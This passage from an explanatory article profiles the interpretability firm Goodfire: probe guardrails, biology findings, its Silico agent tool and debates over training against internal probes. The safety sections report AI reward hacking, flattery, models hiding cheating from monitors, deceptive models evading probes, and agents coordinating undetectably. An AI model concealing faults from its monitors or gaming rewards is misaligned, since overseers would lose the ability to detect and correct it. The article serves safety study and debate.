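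The arithmetic strongly supports his claim. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, 1,000 linear probes, one per rule, need about 4 million multiplications for each token. Running an eight-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion, so the probes would add about 0.05 per cent to the computation.

Rakuten gave Goodfire a chance to test this on real messages, because it wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from what people typed to its AI agents before passing the text on. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* explains that, for privacy reasons, the team could train only on invented messages, although the system had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. The system also had to classify every token, so that Rakuten could delete an address and keep the rest of the sentence. Bissell recalled on Latent Space that the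 way models split Japanese text into tokens had caused bugs that left the team "pulling our hair out".

The team ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B, converted the activations from a middle layer into SAE features, and trained a classifier on those. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged items that really are private) with recall *R* (the share of private items that the system flags):

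F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The classifier scored 96 per cent, while the same Llama model scored 51 per cent when the team prompted it to find the private details. Larger models did about as well as the classifier when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. (A separate Goodfire announcement gives the lower figure as 15 times.) Rakuten put the system into production, and Deng said in February 2026 that it checked all the company's user queries every day.

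This is good evidence that probes can beat expensive judges, but it doesn't test the strongest version of Balsam's argument. Rakuten still runs a second model, a Llama "sidecar" that works alongside the one answering the user, and the saving comes largely from the sidecar's small size. Goodfire also fine-tuned a considerably smaller model, DeBERTa, as a baseline. DeBERTa matched the SAE classifier when the system had to mark exactly where an item began and ended, and beat it when finding half of the item was enough. Goodfire's answer to why anyone would then choose a probe was, "For some contexts, you shouldn't!" Probes have an advantage when a customer later wants to check for something new, because Goodfire can add another probe to the same sidecar at almost no cost, without retraining the existing ones.

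The SAE was more useful here than in most earlier research. Classifiers that used its features lost less accuracy on real messages than those trained on raw activations, although raw activations did better on English alone. Deng thought the SAE features helped because the training data was noisy, since raw activations had worked better in other projects with cleaner data. Balsam now says that nearly every leading AI developer, except perhaps OpenAI, uses guardrails based on probes. If so, he was right about the method, but Goodfire's richest potential customers can build these guardrails themselves.

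### Reading science out of models

Goodfire came to scientific work almost by accident. Deng said that health institutions contacted the company after hearing a podcast, when Goodfire was about three months old and nobody on the team had a background in health care. The work fit an argument McGrath had made in 2024, that a model which predicts better than any existing theory probably contains something scientists don't know.

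In Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, Goodfire found features that matched structures biologists already knew, which was a useful check. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that the harder question was whether the other features represented unknown biology or only steps in the model's own calculations. McGrath thought such steps could still be informative, because physicists use velocity to describe the world even though it isn't an object anyone can see. A biologist deciding which experiment to pay for would still want to know whether a feature represented biology or only a step in the calculation.

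The Alzheimer's study went further because it produced a claim that people could test without the model. Prima Mente, a company working on brain diseases, had trained a model called Pleiades on cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The company used the model's internal representations to predict which patients had Alzheimer's, then asked Goodfire to find out how the predictions worked.

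Balsam set out the answer on The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026. Earlier attempts to detect Alzheimer's from this kind of DNA had used chemical marks on the fragments, called methylation, and the types of cell they came from. Pleiades relied overwhelmingly on how long the fragments were. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but Balsam's team had not seen it in the Alzheimer's literature. Goodfire and Prima Mente then built a much simpler predictor, a logistic regression. A model of this kind estimates the chance of disease as

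1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …))

where each *z* is a measurement of the sample, each *w* is a weight fitted to the data, and *b* is a constant. Balsam said it recovered "a lot of the performance" of the original, and that it generalised better than published baselines to an independent group of patients.

That simple replacement is the most persuasive part, because a regression built on fragment length would probably have done badly if fragment length had been only a by-product of what the model was really using. But Balsam gave no patient numbers or accuracy scores. He called the work a pilot study that needed more groups of patients, and said laboratory experiments were still under consideration. Bissell had been less careful a month earlier, when he told Latent Space that the work had found "novel biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease".

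Testing more patients matters because a model can also learn a shortcut. Bissell gave the example of a genomics model that picks up a person's ancestry instead of the relevant biology. Fragment length might partly reflect how a clinic stored its blood samples, and testing one independent group of patients makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. Goodfire's work would be useful to its customer, Prima Mente, either way, because Prima Mente needs to know if its model has learned a shortcut. Balsam suggested that this may be the first time anyone has learned something new by studying a model. Researchers in McGrath's field had already extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, so "first in medicine" would be a safer claim.

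### From seven-figure contracts to Silico

By March 2026 Goodfire was earning money by sending researchers to work with customers on the customers' models. Balsam said the deals "start in the seven figure range". They include guardrails and help adapting models, although he admitted that much of the adaptation still used "more traditional training techniques". Customers were therefore partly paying for good machine-learning engineers, so the size of the contracts doesn't show how much the interpretability itself is worth.

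That summer Goodfire launched Silico, a former internal tool that offers some of the same expertise for $1,000 per seat per month. A user asks a question about a model, and AI agents plan and run the experiments, using instructions that Goodfire's researchers wrote by hand. Balsam wants users to feel like a professor with a hundred graduate students. Users can inspect the code behind each result, or copy a shared project and take it in a new direction.

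The subscription buys credits for roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or about $23 to $46 each. Users can also spend the credits on GPU time, and Goodfire doesn't charge for computing if they bring their own. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the company was "not currently making significant money at this price". He hoped to double the number of experiments within a month or two and to lower the price over time. At the current price, a million-dollar contract would pay for 83 seats for a year. Labenz asked whether Goodfire was undercutting itself, and Balsam replied that better agents make skilled operators more valuable, so the company would keep selling both.

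Steering is one of many experimental techniques in Silico. During a one-day internal hackathon, Goodfire's staff steered a protein generator towards designs that should bind better to their targets. Balsam said they also removed half of some models' parameters without losing performance. In one outside user's training run, the model had begun every answer with the same token. The user fixed this by editing the weights directly instead of repeating the run. The inference company Baseten has used Silico to look for ways to reduce the memory a model needs while it answers. These projects are closer to general machine-learning research than to the feature dials of 2024, which gives Silico a larger market but also puts it in competition with ordinary coding agents. Balsam argues that Silico's advantages over those agents are better research judgement and the ability to handle trillion-parameter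 models. He said users often praised its judgement, but that Goodfire still hoped to find ways to measure it.

### "Dozens of interpretability companies"

In 2024 Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that there would be "dozens of interpretability companies" building on one another, though he didn't say when. Some would make tools for regulators and auditors, and others would help developers write prompts or choose training data. He said Goodfire would be "foundational to all of it".

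Goodfire's own role has developed less smoothly. Ember was the obvious foundation for other companies to build on, but Goodfire shut it down. Silico is a second attempt. Other AI companies already use it for their own research, but they don't yet seem to be building interpretability products on it. The wider industry was also still small in early 2026. One of the Latent Space hosts was then planning an interpretability track for a European engineering conference. He called it "a little bit of a bet" and thought it would in effect be the first industry conference on the subject.

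Balsam was right that interpretability would have many uses, but it may not take dozens of companies to serve them. The large AI developers already run their own probes, and OpenAI has explored buying Goodfire. A general research agent could also do much of the work he once expected separate firms to do.

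## Safety, and whether interpretability should guide training

Balsam started Goodfire to reduce the risks of AI. In May 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution his main safety argument, which was that researchers would use interpretability to find out whether any alignment method (one meant to make AI systems act as people intend) had worked. Behavioural tests can't fully establish this, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

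Goodfire's essay on optimism, from the same year, used ChatGPT as an example. In April 2025 an update made the chatbot flatter people extravagantly and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had tested the update but learned of the problem from users, because its tests revealed little about what training had changed inside the model.

In February 2026 the founders proposed using interpretability during training to control what a model learns. McGrath calls this intentional design and sets out the plan in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, which McGrath compares to steering a bus using a fogged-up rear-view mirror. He wants a tool that shows what a model is about to learn from each piece of data, so that developers can choose what to accept or reject.

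### Sums in pirate speech

McGrath's example is a text in which someone does simple sums while talking like a pirate. Training a model on many such texts makes it better at arithmetic, but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time.

To separate these lessons, McGrath looks inside backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight should change to reduce the training error. Along the way, backpropagation calculates a gradient *g*ₜ for the activations at each token *t*, which shows how changing them would affect the error. McGrath compares this gradient with the directions of SAE features. If feature *i* has direction *d*ᵢ and strength *a*ᵢₜ at token *t*, its score is

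*s*ᵢ = the average over all tokens of *a*ᵢₜ(*d*ᵢ · *g*ₜ)

A large score, positive or negative, means that the text strongly affects that feature. In McGrath's example, the text affected features for arithmetic and pirate speech, but also features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which nobody had meant to teach.

A language model could then read the features' labels and compare them with a developer's instructions, such as "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate". McGrath thinks this would use human feedback much better than a single score does. If a model could learn from one example what now takes 100, developers could spend 100 times as much computing power on each example without raising the total. He told The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026 that, for now, some versions add substantially to the computing power needed.

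He admits there are easier ways to remove pirate speech, such as generating the same sums in plain English. Intentional design would be more valuable for side effects that developers hadn't thought of.

### Why deleting the pirate fails

The obvious remedy is to remove the pirate part of the gradient. If *d* is the pirate direction, with length one, developers can replace *g* with

*g* − (*g* · *d*)*d*

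The result has no component along *d*, so the update no longer pushes directly on that feature. McGrath says this works "very poorly". He calls it fighting backprop, and says "gradient descent will always win". The training text is still in pirate speech, so talking like a pirate still reduces the error, and other parts of the model can produce it. If developers block this learning halfway through the network, a later layer learns it instead.

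The alternative is to change what the data encourages. His favourite example is inoculation prompting, which addresses reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns rewards by exploiting flaws in its training tasks. If the prompt forbids this but the tasks still reward it, the model learns both to cheat and to ignore its instructions. If the prompt allows cheating in this case, a model that cheats is still following instructions, so the habit is less likely to spread to other situations. Balsam also gave the example of preventative steering, in which developers turn up an unwanted trait during training so that the weights don't need to change to produce it.

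Inoculation prompting works only for problems that developers foresee. McGrath wants to combine its principle with his method of reading gradients, so that the intervention depends on what each example teaches. He writes that algorithms exist for keeping the arithmetic and leaving out the pirate speech, but in the essay he only names related techniques and doesn't explain how Goodfire's algorithms work.

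The method also depends on how well researchers understand the model. Flattery probably relies on a model's ability to guess what people think, and removing that ability would make the model worse at following requests. Developers would need to block only the use of that ability for flattery. A lesson meant for every day of the week is also of little use if it changes only the model's representation of Monday. McGrath is focusing on the later stages of training, when most concepts have already formed. He said most people in the field think even this is hard and "possibly doomed to fail".

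### The hallucination experiment

In its first detailed test, Goodfire tried to stop a model from making up facts. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

To create labelled data, the team had Gemma answer questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the factual claims in its answers and checked them by searching the web. The team then trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's judgements. One probe found where each claim began and ended, and another estimated the chance that the claim was false.

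When that chance was high enough, the system prompted Gemma in a separate context to keep, retract or correct the claim. The system could then insert the response into the original answer before Gemma continued writing.

Two more probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the mistake. The team used their scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new Gemma's text, rather than the activations of the Gemma being trained. The team multiplied each score by ratings for legibility and relevance so that gibberish couldn't get a high reward.

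The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer mistakes in the first place, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. McGrath says the last effect occurs because the corrections stop one mistake leading to others and give the model examples of checking its own work.

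So most of the benefit depended on extra steps taken while the model answered. The system generated 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim and used the probes to choose one. An untrained Gemma with the same monitor and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent. Training still added a lot to the full system, but the 10 per cent figure better reflects its effect on the model alone.

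Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimated that using Gemini would have cost $344,064.

McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that the number of claims in the answers didn't fall. That is true of the trained model alone, which made 63.4 claims per answer compared with 63.6 before training, but the number fell to 59.1 with inserted corrections. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, although MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The monitor missed 44 per cent of hallucinations, and the system mishandled 42 per cent of those it caught. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final marks, so its errors could have affected both, though the team checked samples by hand.

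### Why the copy was frozen

McGrath called it an "extremely bad idea" to attach a probe to a model in training and use backpropagation to lower the probe's score. If the score were *w* · *x* + *b*, its gradient with respect to the activations *x* would be *w*. A small step of size *η* would change *x* to *x* − *ηw* and lower the score by *η*‖*w*‖², possibly without changing a word of the output.

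With a frozen copy, the new model can change the score only by changing its text, and its only feedback is whether each response scored well or badly. McGrath thinks this made it easier to write good corrections than to fool the probe. A model could still learn false phrases that the frozen copy represents as true, but the team could check for that with Gemini and a web search. When training went on too long, Gemma became incoherent before it fooled the probe.

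The probes also still worked on the trained model's own activations, which surprised McGrath. This is weaker evidence than it sounds for the hallucination monitor, because the rewards came from the other two probes and training never pushed directly against the monitor. Training did push directly against the reward probes, and they still worked about equally well for choosing corrections, whether applied to the original model or the trained one.

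### The most forbidden technique

Critics object that training a model against a detector can hide a fault and ruin the detector. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique". Suppose training rewards a model whenever a deception probe detects nothing. An honest model would earn the reward, but so would a deceptive one whose activations no longer trigger the probe, and the probe could no longer distinguish the two.

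Labenz gave a well-known example from OpenAI, which penalised a model when its written reasoning mentioned cheating. Cheating fell at first and then returned, but the model no longer mentioned it. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that training against deception detectors leads to this kind of concealment in some setups but not others.

A commenter on *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) pointed out that developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning, and then its activations. If they train on activations too, they may have no independent check left. The commenter also feared that AI companies would adopt any method of training on activations that seemed useful, unless someone had already shown that it caused concealment.

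Choosing among parts of a gradient may not avoid the problem. When Satya Benson asked about Goodfire's plan in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), one person replied that the plan would help only if developers could correctly interpret every part of the gradient. Otherwise, the training pressure would move to the parts they didn't understand. SAEs still leave some of a model's activations unexplained, which leaves plenty of room for this to happen.

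### The case for trying

McGrath accepts much of the objection. Anthropic plans to use interpretability as a final test of its models, and McGrath's first rule is not to undermine that plan. He told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody should yet use intentional design on frontier models, the most capable ones. Balsam said he wouldn't recommend using it to make a model less deceptive, and that some faults might always be off limits. Hallucination is a safer place to start, because mistakes in these experiments do little harm and can be found with a web search, which can't show whether a model is being deceptive.

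McGrath's main proposal is to use different tools for training and testing. Training tools run on every example, so they must use little compute. Developers might use SAEs for this, then examine the finished model with slower methods, including AI agents with plenty of time to investigate. Goodfire concedes in its essay that many tools share assumptions, such as superposition, which limits how independent the final test can be.

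Balsam also argues that monitoring may not be enough. Good monitors might catch a model's faults if its weights stay fixed after release, but future models may keep learning as people use them, so a model could change after passing its audit. In that case, he says, controlling training is the only option. "I think we have to grab the steering wheel," he told The Cognitive Revolution in the summer of 2026.

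Some researchers outside Goodfire defend the work without recommending that anyone use it on frontier models yet. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, whose author has worked on similar methods, describes frozen probes as less worrying than probes that developers keep retraining, because retraining may push a model towards activations that no probe can read. The post also questions how much there is to lose so far: "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." Steven Byrnes, replying to Benson, compared the idea to human compassion. People feel rewarded when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy, and this response to an internal state usually lasts for life. He thought AI might need something similar, though probably not built with Goodfire's methods.

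The founders' caution will matter less if someone else controls the technology. In a discussion on *themanxloiner's shortform* (2026), McGrath said frontier developers were unlikely customers, because they would demand exclusive deals and could build the tools themselves. He wouldn't rule out selling to them, since they might want harmless monitoring tools. A critic replied that a frontier company was more likely to buy Goodfire outright. OpenAI later explored doing so.

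### Auditing games

McGrath said he would want serious auditing games before anyone used intentional design on a frontier model. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it. Researchers could plant the same fault in many models, train half of them with rewards from a probe, and then give auditors tools that had not been used in the training.

The result should include both the faults that remain and the faults that auditors miss. If *p* is the chance that a model is still faulty and *m* is the chance that an audit misses the fault, the chance of approving a faulty model is *p* × *m*. If *p* is 10 per cent and *m* is 20 per cent, that chance is 2 per cent. Suppose training against a probe halves *p* to 5 per cent but raises *m* to 60 per cent. The model is now less likely to be faulty, but the chance of approving a faulty one has risen to 3 per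 cent.

Researchers also need to know whether they can train a new probe on the finished model, and whether different tools fail at the same time. Balsam said in the summer that Goodfire had used internal rewards successfully on models with up to a trillion parameters, but he wasn't sure the methods would keep working through very long reinforcement learning runs. If new probes and slower tools still found planted deception after such a run, critics would have much less reason for their main fear. If they all failed at the same time, McGrath's plan for separate tools wouldn't work.

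### Checking the data first

Goodfire has a more cautious method called predictive data debugging, much of which takes place before training. Developers run their training data through the model and see which features become active. These features predict fairly well what the data will strengthen, so an unexpected feature is a warning, and developers can trace it to particular examples.

Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he thinks this works because a model gets most of its abilities from its initial training on huge amounts of text, while later training mostly makes existing behaviours more likely. He acknowledged that researchers dispute this view of training, and that heavy reinforcement learning may have made it less true.

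Once developers find a problem, they can remove the examples or penalise the feature during training. Goodfire's researchers found that both options worked about equally well and had similar side effects. Removing examples doesn't reward the model for changing activations that auditors may want to read, which is a good reason to prefer it when there is enough data. It is harder in reinforcement learning, because the model generates new examples as it trains. Goodfire hopes to discard the bad ones or control what the model learns from them. Balsam said the team had repeated its original results on Kimi and GLM, two families of large Chinese open models.

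### What Goodfire keeps private

In March 2026 the founders said they were withholding some results on intentional design. McGrath gave commercial reasons, but he also wanted to be able to back out if the research proved dangerous, because if Goodfire published every step except the last and then found that the last was harmful, others could finish the work. He said he was being more "cagey" than he liked as a scientist. Labenz pointed out that secrecy has risks too, because OpenAI, in its paper on hidden cheating, had warned other developers about a mistake they might otherwise have made. Balsam said Goodfire would publish more as it became confident in its results, and wouldn't withhold a solution to alignment for profit.

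Critics had other reasons to distrust Goodfire. One said in the discussion with themanxloiner that the company had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath wouldn't discuss the details but said the company's standard paperwork no longer included such agreements. He also promised that Goodfire wouldn't work on self-improving superintelligence.

Balsam raised the subject himself in the summer. "We are not secretly doing RSI in the back room," he said, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He added that Goodfire had published nearly all its research. Outsiders can't verify that, but Goodfire's most obvious contribution to automated AI research, Silico, is openly on sale.

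### Pace, open models and misuse

Balsam would like AI progress to slow down. He signed the "pacing the frontier" letter, which called for international cooperation to control and slow the technology. Ideally, he said, companies would build perhaps one more generation of models and then pause "for a little while". He expected that generation to transform the economy and speed up science, with mostly manageable risks. He wanted people to use the pause to decide whether they were ready for more, but didn't say how long it should last or who would enforce it. He also wants many more people doing AI research, which Silico makes easier, so his position depends on the extra research helping safety more than it speeds up the race to build stronger models.

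He said developers should agree to avoid one training method: rewarding a group of cooperating agents for their joint success. He feared the agents would learn to coordinate in ways people couldn't detect, and speculated that this had caused a recent incident at OpenAI. But he opposed banning whole families of techniques, because the risk depends on how developers use them and how closely they measure the results.

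Balsam still thinks open models do more good than harm. He described the most capable models as cyber weapons, but said defenders need them too, and that many organisations can't get into the restricted defence programmes run by Anthropic and OpenAI. Labenz had heard a professor in China argue that the newest Kimi model was safe to release partly because few individuals could run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Balsam called this a bad argument because anyone can pay a hosting company for access.

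His defence of open models is less convincing for biology, because people can't patch their bodies the way they patch software. Balsam said he was "pretty worried" about biological risks and expected them to appear in ways as strange and surprising as the recent cyber incidents. At Goodfire's one-day hackathon, staff used Silico to build classifiers that could flag dangerous output from protein models.

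Silico could help someone remove a model's safeguards. Its agents use only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Goodfire adds its own guardrails, including monitors that read activations. Customers who want to do cybersecurity research have to talk to the company first. Balsam would let a user remove a small open model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but would not allow this for an agent with trillions of parameters. He said deciding when to apply guardrails was harder than building them. He wouldn't explain in detail how they worked because that would help people get around them.
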